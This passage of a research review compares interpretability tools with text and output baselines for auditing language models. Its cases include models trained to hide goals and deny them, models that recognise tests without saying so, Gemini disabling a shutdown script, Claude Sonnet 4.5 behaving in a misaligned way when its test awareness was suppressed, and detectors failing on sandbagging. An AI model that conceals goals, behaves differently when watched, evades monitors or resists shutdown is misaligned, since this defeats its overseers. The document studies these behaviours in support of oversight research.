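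| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

True explanations raised accuracy by 8.8 points and false ones lowered it by 1.9. The harm was small, probably because the auditor could check each explanation against the ten answers. False explanations still misled the auditor somewhat, since it named the fields they contained more often than chance would predict (21.8% against 15.2%).

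RelP scored about 79% in all three conditions. It did worse than true explanations and better than false or missing ones, so it took the lead because the explanations got worse. When explanations were false or missing, the two gradient methods beat the baseline of the ten answers alone by about 3 to 5 points. The logit lens and SAE features stayed within about a point of that baseline. Circuit tracing, which maps how features influence one another on the way to the answer, scored 1.7 and 2.3 points below it in two of the conditions.

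### Fields that are present and fields that decide

The plain gradient method starts from the difference between the model's scores for its two possible answers:

Δ = logit("yes") − logit("no")

It takes the gradient of Δ at each token's embedding, then adds up the sizes of these gradients across each field's tokens. A high total means changing the field would shift the model towards one answer or the other. RelP is similar but changes the backward calculation through some parts of the network.

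Zhong and colleagues give the outputs of several tools for a model that says "yes" to any used car. The case was a white 2016 BMW priced at $37,259. When the researchers made the model continue from "yes, because", the model added nothing. RelP gave the car's condition the highest score (7.85), followed by its price (6.82) and year (4.80). In the later layers, the logit lens mostly listed versions of "yes", an answer the auditor already knew. Even after the researchers filtered the SAE features for relevant words, many were about cars in general, such as "references to the BMW brand and its products". One feature did concern the car's condition, but it could be active whenever a description mentions condition, whether or not the model's decision depends on it.

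The researchers think most of the tools failed because they show which fields are present, while gradients show which ones affect the decision. To test this, they took 80 car models and measured what determined the score each tool gave a field. With the logit lens, 47% of the variation in scores depended on which field it was and only 2% on whether the model's rule used that field. With RelP the figures were 3% and 56%, and with plain gradients 5% and 19%. For SAEs, the researchers added up the activity of features whose descriptions mentioned a field. These totals did no better than chance at separating the fields the rule used from the others, but the descriptions, the features or both could be at fault.

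Identifying the right fields doesn't give the auditor the whole rule. For example, if risk matters and the ten cases include a "no" at a risk of 55 and a "yes" at 90, the threshold could be anywhere in between. This is why gradients helped more with finding the fields than with predicting answers. For rules with four fields and no explanation, RelP raised the auditor's F1 score for naming the right fields from 34.0% to 56.7%, but raised its accuracy in predicting answers only from 57.2% to 60.8%.

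### A better use of the same ten answers

The limit on a tool's gain assumes an ideal auditor, and GPT-5.1 was not one. Zhong and colleagues also tested a simple program that uses no internals, explanations or language model. It generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that get any of the ten answers wrong, and predicts each new case by a vote of the remaining trees. It was right 77.1% of the time for models with no explanations, 76.3% for models with truthful explanations and 78.5% for models with false ones.

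The program therefore did about as well as GPT-5.1 with plain gradients. On models with false explanations, it came within 0.2 points of RelP. Much of the gradient methods' gain in accuracy could come from helping GPT-5.1 use the ten answers better. The program has an advantage because it uses the fact that every rule is a decision tree. A real auditor wouldn't know this, but the information doesn't come from the model's activations.

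The evidence for gradients is stronger on naming the fields. RelP beat the program's F1 score by 5 to 10 points, and plain gradients beat it by 3 to 6. Gradients probably reveal something that is hard to get from ten answers. Giving the program both the answers and the gradient scores would show how much the scores add once the answers are fully used.

An auditor that could ask more questions, using cases it chose itself, might not need gradients. Pando established which fields each model used from outputs alone, by changing one field at a time, 10,000 times each, and checking whether the answer changed. Its auditors couldn't do this because they were given random cases, whereas AuditBench's auditor could choose its own. Gradients approximate this test for every field at once from a single case, so their advantage is largest when auditors have few answers to work from. With three cases instead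 of ten, RelP's lead over the answers alone was about 10 points for models with false or missing explanations.

Pando's models are small, and their rules depend on fields named in the prompt, whereas a real hidden objective may depend on something the model has to infer. Pando also uses a fixed pipeline of GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1, so a tool could fail because GPT-5.1 misread its output. To see how much better an auditor could do, Pando used an AI agent to try 78 variants over about 25 hours. The best one beat RelP by only 1 to 2 points, and the agent found no new source of information in SAE features, attention weights or other activations.

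The false explanations are artificial too. Each one comes after the answer, and the model learned to produce it separately, with no incentive to mislead. Tools that work on these models might fail on one that has learned to conceal its reasons.

### Recognising a test without mentioning it

To measure whether a model knows it is being tested, developers often search its reasoning for statements saying so. The UK AI Security Institute found that this method can mislead. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests more often than Opus 4.5 (45.5% against 12.5%), but it mentioned being tested less often while working (2.3% against 11.0%).

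Activations might reveal awareness that a model doesn't put into words, but checking such a method requires knowing which prompts the model recognised as tests. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a model to mark them:

1. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a company whose "X100" models put the symbol § in an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated.
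2. The model began to use the symbol, but it also discussed evaluations and the symbol in its reasoning. A second language model edited these discussions out.
3. They trained the model on the edited versions, and then to prefer them to the originals.

When a system prompt identified the model as an X100, the symbol appeared in 99.7% of its answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and in 14.8% of its answers to prompts from real users. Adding to the system prompt that the model was not being evaluated cut the rate to below 1% on every dataset. This is good evidence that the symbol's appearance depends on more than the format of the question.

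Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict whether an answer would contain the symbol, using activations from before it appeared. They built every method on the original model, so none could have learned what the symbol means. Four of the ten probes came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one saying that the user is real and one saying that the user is an evaluator. The other six came from reasoning in which the original model mentioned tests. The researchers also used the Jacobian Lens, which resembles the logit lens but also estimates the average effect of the remaining layers. They applied it in 22 ways, some of which compared words such as "benchmark" with words such as "customer". Finally, they asked an activation oracle whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment.

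The table gives AUROC for the best version of each method just before the model began its reasoning, which was the most informative point.

| Prompts | Probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users (WildChat) | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| Reasoning problems (BBH) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| Harmful requests with added test cues (EvalAwareBench) | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
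| Harmful tasks with hints of a test (Triggers) | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

None of the methods worked reliably, and the medians are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best versions using these same scores. They also tried 12 neutral directions unrelated to tests. The 95th percentile of those directions' scores had a median of 0.692 across the four datasets, higher than the best probe's median. The oracle's training added little, since the same model reached 0.580 without it.

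The study lacks the most important text baseline, a reader given the whole prompt. On the reasoning problems, however, the prompt's first word, either "Answer" or "Make", is enough to predict the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973, well above all three methods in the table.

A language model read only the target's reasoning and looked for signs that the target had recognised a test question. It found them in 93 of the 714 reasoning traces that led to the symbol and in 26 of the 2,743 that didn't, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.56. The internal methods had higher median AUROCs, but the two results come from different mixtures of prompts.

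The symbol is also an imperfect label. On the Triggers prompts, the original model's reasoning suggested 27% of the time that the user was testing it, yet the trained model used the symbol in only 4.8% of its answers. On tool-use tasks, it rarely used the symbol even when told that it was being evaluated. If the model sometimes recognises a test without using the symbol, a probe that correctly detects this would be scored as wrong. The near-chance scores on Triggers may partly reflect this problem.

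One of the directions that failed as a detector still changed the model's behaviour. It was built from 16 pairs of contrasting prompts and had a median AUROC of 0.485. Adding it to the activations raised the rate of the symbol on real users' prompts from 14.8% to 37.5%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 0.9%. AxBench found the reverse for a linear probe, which detected concepts well but steered poorly.

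### When internals can beat outputs

In both studies, other evidence was available when the explanation was uninformative. Pando's auditors had the ten answers, and a reader of the evaluation prompts would have had cues such as the first word. Output probabilities can also help, as they did when models denied having hidden goals. Hollinsworth and colleagues took exam questions that a model always answered the same way, then added a hint to make it change its answer. They kept only responses that didn't mention the hint, and asked whether the model would have given the same answer without it. On most of the larger models, the best probes and the probabilities of "yes" and "no" both identified the changed answers almost perfectly. The probes did better on three models, including the two with the fewest active parameters.

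Gradients succeeded in Pando partly because the auditor knew which answer it wanted to explain, so it could measure how each field affected the choice between "yes" and "no". An auditor looking for unspoken awareness of a test doesn't know which output that awareness affects, so it has no obvious quantity to take the gradient of. The methods that Donnelly and colleagues tried had to recognise the awareness itself. The two studies suggest that internals are most likely to be more useful than outputs when the auditor knows the behaviour but not its cause, and can ask few questions. The comparison is only suggestive, since Donnelly and colleagues did not test gradient attribution and used a much larger model.

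Internal tools also help only if the hidden state is active when the auditor tests the model. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. At a 2% false alarm rate, their probe caught 94% of the denials made to enterprise customers. When the system prompt described the user as a free customer, the model behaved normally, and the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials. The researchers suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when it is talking to free customers. An auditor who tested the model only as a free customer would probably have missed the goal with or without the probe.

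## Which baselines should an interpretability paper report?

The baselines a paper needs depend on what it claims. A paper about what a model learned in training needs to compare the model with an untrained network, but a paper proposing a monitor that takes little compute does not. The table lists the minimum baselines for each kind of claim.

| Claim | Minimum controls |
|---|---|
| A classifier can read a property from the activations | Guessing the most common label; a simple text classifier |
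| The model learned the property in training | The same method on an untrained network |
| Finetuning added something to the model | The same tool on the model before finetuning |
| The activations reveal something that the text and outputs do not | A strong language model given all the text that the activations reflect; the target model asked directly; its output probabilities and reasoning; the same text with a different internal state |
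| A verbalizer describes what is in the activations | The verbalizer without activations; a language model given the text |
| An attribution map shows what the model relied on | A random ranking; a ranking made from the input alone; an untrained network |
| The model uses the property | An intervention on the activations, compared with an equally large change in a random direction |
| A tool helps an auditor | The same auditor without the tool, with as many questions and good black-box prompts |
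| A monitor saves compute | The best text monitor that the same budget would buy |

### Reasons for each control, and when to skip it

A simple text classifier takes minutes to train and shows when a few words are enough to predict the labels in a dataset. In AxBench, a classifier using word counts detected concepts about as well as SAE features. Researchers can skip this control when every example has the same text, because the classifier could then only guess.

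A strong language model catches much that a word-count classifier misses, but the simple classifier is still needed, since word counts beat GPT-5.2 at predicting when a model would stop reasoning. A paper can leave out the language model if it claims only that a layer makes some property easy for a linear classifier to detect, because the fair comparison is then with an equally simple classifier applied to the text.

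One baseline is to ask the target model a direct question and compare its probabilities for "yes" and "no", which can contradict the answer it gives. On models that denied hidden goals, this worked as well as a probe. It requires querying the model, so an auditor who has only old transcripts can't use it. A paper should include the model's reasoning and output probabilities in the comparison whenever the eventual user would have them, but not if a monitor has to act before the model has written anything.

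An untrained network shows how much of a result comes from passing words through any network, trained or not. This baseline is irrelevant to whether a detector works or saves compute. For claims about finetuning, the model before finetuning is a closer comparison because it already has the same general knowledge as the finetuned model. Outside auditors may be unable to use it if the developer never released that version.

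Running a verbalizer without activations shows how much it can answer from its own knowledge. One oracle detected censorship in more cases without activations than with them. A useful second control is to give the verbalizer activations from an unrelated text, so that it still receives its usual kind of input. Tools with no knowledge of their own, such as the logit lens, don't need either control.

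The strictest test gives different models the same text, so that anyone who sees only the text can only guess which model processed it. An activation oracle passed such a test by naming secret words more often than any input-only method could. But researchers usually have to train several models to run this test, and it does not apply when the label describes the text itself.

### What makes a comparison fair

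Pando meets several of the conditions for a fair comparison. Zhong and colleagues gave every language-model auditor the same ten cases, pair of models and prompts, so only the extra information differed.

If a probe trains on 1,000 labelled transcripts, the language model it is compared with should get the same transcripts and labels, either for finetuning or as examples in its prompt. Tuning effort matters just as much. Suppose a team tries five kinds of probe on each of 30 layers but writes only one prompt for the language model. If all the methods are equally good and each score has an independent random error of about one point, the best of the 150 probes will look about 2.6 points better than it is. Choosing the probe on separate validation data removes this inflation, but the team should still put a comparable effort into finding a good prompt.

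Both methods also need a test on data from a different source, because their ranking can change. GPT-5.2 was better than a linear probe at detecting a hint's influence on familiar questions, but another probe beat GPT-5.2 on new ones. For oracles, *Building Better Activation Oracles* also recommends AUROC on yes-or-no questions and activations from at least 20 tokens. Papers should report compute in a separate column, because combining it with accuracy in one score would hide the tradeoff. A probe that is two points less accurate but uses a millionth of the compute may be better for screening every conversation and worse for a single important audit.

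A fair comparison also needs an uncertainty estimate for the difference between the methods. Pando reports a separate 90% interval for each method. On models that buy cars and give no explanations, the agent produced by Pando's automated search scored 82.7 ± 3.3%, and the gradient method RelP scored 80.7 ± 3.7%. Zhong and colleagues point out that the intervals overlap, but this doesn't settle whether the agent is better, because both methods were tested on the same models, some of which are hard for every method. Subtracting the two scores model by model removes this shared difficulty and usually gives a narrower interval for the difference.

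If a and b are the half-widths of the separate intervals, and r is the correlation between the two methods' scores across models, the half-width for the difference is

√(a² + b² − 2rab)

With r = 0.8, the interval's half-width is √(3.3² + 3.7² − 2 × 0.8 × 3.3 × 3.7) ≈ 2.2. The gain of 2.0 points then has an interval from −0.2 to 4.2, so the agent may be no better than RelP. Pando doesn't report r, so the table shows how the interval depends on it. The last column shows the same for the gain from giving an auditor plain gradients in addition to the ten answers.

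| Correlation r | Search agent minus RelP (gain 2.0) | Gradients minus answers alone (gain 2.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.0 to 7.0 | −0.3 to 6.1 |
| 0.5 | −1.5 to 5.5 | 0.6 to 5.2 |
| 0.8 | −0.2 to 4.2 | 1.5 to 4.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.9 to 3.9 |

The search agent's gain is undecided unless the correlation r is above 0.84. The search also used car-buying models to choose among its 78 variants, which may have inflated the score, and the gain on the other two subjects was only 1.4 points. The gain from plain gradients is decided if r is above 0.17. Differences in the size of the hidden rule would alone produce an r of about 0.5, because both auditors get about 95% right on rules with one field and less than 60% on rules with four. The gain from gradients is therefore probably real, even though the separate intervals, 77.9 ± 2.2 and 75.0 ± 2.3, also overlap.

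### Explanations as statistical estimates

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared to respond by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has a similar problem, and proposes treating every explanation as an estimate from limited data.

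Under the proposal, researchers first state three things: which questions the explanation should answer, what form it may take, and how to measure its errors. For a lie probe, the questions could be whether each of a set of statements is a lie, the form a linear classifier, and the error the share of wrong answers. The best explanation e is the one with the lowest average error,

L(e) = average over questions q of D(true answer to q, e's answer to q)

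where D measures how wrong an answer is. Researchers then report how large the remaining error is, how much the result varies with the data and settings, and whether other explanations fit equally well.

They also test the result against random computation. The same analysis runs on B random versions of the network, and the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

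If all 20 random versions score lower than the real network, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is low enough for one test at the usual 5% level. With the simplest correction for multiple tests (Bonferroni), a search over 12 layers needs at least 239 random versions, because the threshold for each layer is 5% divided by 12, or 1/240.

The paper tried the test on three probes, with 100 random networks for each. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed only at the middle layers. The third probe predicted the coordinates of places from a small Pythia model, whose random versions kept the trained word embeddings. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to 0.38 after the random layers. By the final layers, the trained model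 was about 25 standard deviations above the random versions, although the paper describes the trained layers' improvement as slight. A small gain can be many standard deviations above the random networks when those networks barely differ from one another, so papers should also report the size of the gain.

Each kind of randomisation tests something different. Shuffling the labels tests whether a probe could have found a pattern in noise. Randomising one block of layers tests what that block contributes. Randomly rotating the activations can test a method that relies on particular neurons, but not a linear probe trained afterwards, because training can rotate the probe's weights to match. Most of these controls don't require retraining the model, so they are practical for large models too.

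A method that beats a random-network baseline may still do no better than a baseline that uses only the input text. A trained model encodes the meanings of words, which a random network doesn't, but any good reader of the prompt knows those meanings too. Baselines also can't show which of two explanations is right when both fit equally well. If two parts of a network can each produce the right answer, one team might report the first part as the mechanism and another team the second. The paper describes this as the deeper problem and recommends more varied interventions to tell such explanations apart. If the explanations still fit equally well, researchers should report all of them.

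The proposal doesn't cover exploratory work, which looks for hypotheses to test later, or studies of what users understand.

### What papers report now

No survey appears to have counted how often interpretability papers report input-only or output-only baselines. The closest, *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), used a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. According to the model's answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 56% claimed to test whether explanations were faithful to the model being explained, and 11% included a study with users. The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. The survey records what papers claim to have tested, so it counts weak and strong tests alike.

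They also questioned 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Of these, 38% included sanity checks in their evaluation, while 24% had not tested faithfulness or had assumed it. The sample is small, and people who found the methods useful may have been more likely to respond.

Other surveys count different things. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) found that a third of explainability papers from 2014 to 2020 offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few convincing examples. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) counts the papers that test their claims of explainability with people. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) audits ten papers for the assumptions behind their causal claims. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi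 and colleagues found that about half were worded in a way that could suggest more than the evidence supported, for instance when a paper says that a layer "encodes" something but its only evidence is a trained probe.

In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed missing baselines, including comparisons with behavioural methods and random activations, among the field's problems. Counting the papers that report such baselines would not be hard, since it would only mean adding a few questions to the procedure Moshkovitz and colleagues used.

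### Should interpretability have to win on practical tasks?

Marks (2025), in *Downstream Applications as Validation of Interpretability*, argues that researchers should show their insights solving a problem that other methods can't, even a toy problem, because an illusory insight should fail when someone tries to use it. He asks for a "fair fight", in which rival methods have the same access and data, and gives an example from his own work. The task was to train a classifier to predict people's professions from their biographies without relying on gender, using data in which profession and gender were perfectly correlated. The interpretability method, SHIFT, found the parts of the model related to gender and switched them off. Marks and his colleagues compared it with the only reasonable baseline they could think of. He later learned that deleting gendered words from the biographies before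 training works about as well. He concludes that a method should beat the best existing baseline, which its inventors may not know about.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) sets out a research programme based on a similar view at Google DeepMind, where the interpretability team measures progress on practical test tasks and tries the simplest methods first. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's reasoning and traced the behaviour to confusion over conflicting instructions. The model always complied when the prompt gave shutdown priority, so the team didn't need tools for examining the model's internals. Barez, Haklay and colleagues (2026) likewise want to judge interpretability by the decisions and interventions it makes possible.

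The opposing case is that understanding has value no prediction score captures. Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, gives two reasons for trying to understand networks completely. First, outside behaviour may not distinguish between hypotheses, such as whether a model is scheming or honest. Second, people who know why a safety method works are more likely to foresee when it will stop working on future models. In the discussion of the DeepMind post, one critic asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the practical uses of their theories before developing them. Others replied that most progress is incremental. Steinhardt (2025), in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, thinks both camps are right about something important and also miss something.

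The two camps disagree less about baselines than this suggests. DeepMind considers baselines crucial for papers that propose a method, but less important for papers that contribute an insight. Insight papers need a prediction that could turn out wrong. For example, if a single direction in the activations controls refusal, removing it should make the model stop refusing. Gao also wants hard tests, such as replacing a model's activations with those predicted from the explanations and checking whether the model still works. By Gao's account, every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of this sort, so researchers use weaker ones. An input-only baseline, such as predicting each token's average activations, would be useful in such tests too.

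Joshi and colleagues raise a different problem for practical tests: a method can succeed on a test task for reasons that don't apply to the real goal. DeepMind itself gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, which could do perfectly on a benchmark and miss a model that lies strategically. Testing on new data helps, but someone still has to work out which differences between the test and the real goal matter.

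### Do baselines punish young methods?

Every prompting baseline benefits from the years developers have spent training models to follow instructions. A new tool that uses a model's internals may do worse than prompting only because nobody has refined it yet. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that a field can't judge its work by both understanding and practical results, because practical results come to outweigh understanding. If so, researchers might drop slower work on understanding before it could produce anything useful.

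This is a good argument for not abandoning a method after it loses to a baseline once, but not for leaving the result out of the paper. Losing to a keyword search helped researchers find a fault in the standard way of tracing training documents, and fixing it made the method far better. Marks's fair fight also protects new methods to some extent, because it excludes competing methods that need extra data and allows toy tasks. The argument gets weaker with time. DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged them mainly by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations. The team later concluded that it had learned far more from practical tasks, and it gave SAEs lower priority while still recommending them for finding things nobody had thought to look for.

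### Will text readers fail once models hide more?

Some researchers expect future models to reveal less in their answers and reasoning, so a text baseline that outperforms interpretability methods today may be useless later. Tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 give this argument some support. According to DeepMind's account, Anthropic's tests found no misaligned behaviour, partly because the model recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction for "being tested" from its activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Reading the original answers could not have revealed this. But the intervention may have had side effects, and subtracting several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it more likely to blackmail anyone. Subtracting random directions of the same size would help show how much of the change came from removing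 the model's awareness of being tested.

In *Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects*, Marks concludes that standard machine learning is better for problems that are easy to detect from behaviour, so interpretability should concentrate on problems that are harder to detect that way.

However, the argument depends on internal methods continuing to work when text readers fail, and the evidence on this is mixed. Probes for sandbagging fell to chance on models that didn't mention sandbagging, and white-box tools made an auditing agent slightly worse on the models trained most strongly against confessing. If developers train models against an internal detector, the models may also learn to evade it, as one commenter on Gao's post warned. But in Pando, RelP worked about as well whether the models' explanations were true or false.

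Researchers who expect text baselines to fail can test this by training versions of a model whose text reveals less and less, then running the internal method and the strongest text baseline on each version. If they are right, the text baseline's score should fall faster than the internal method's.
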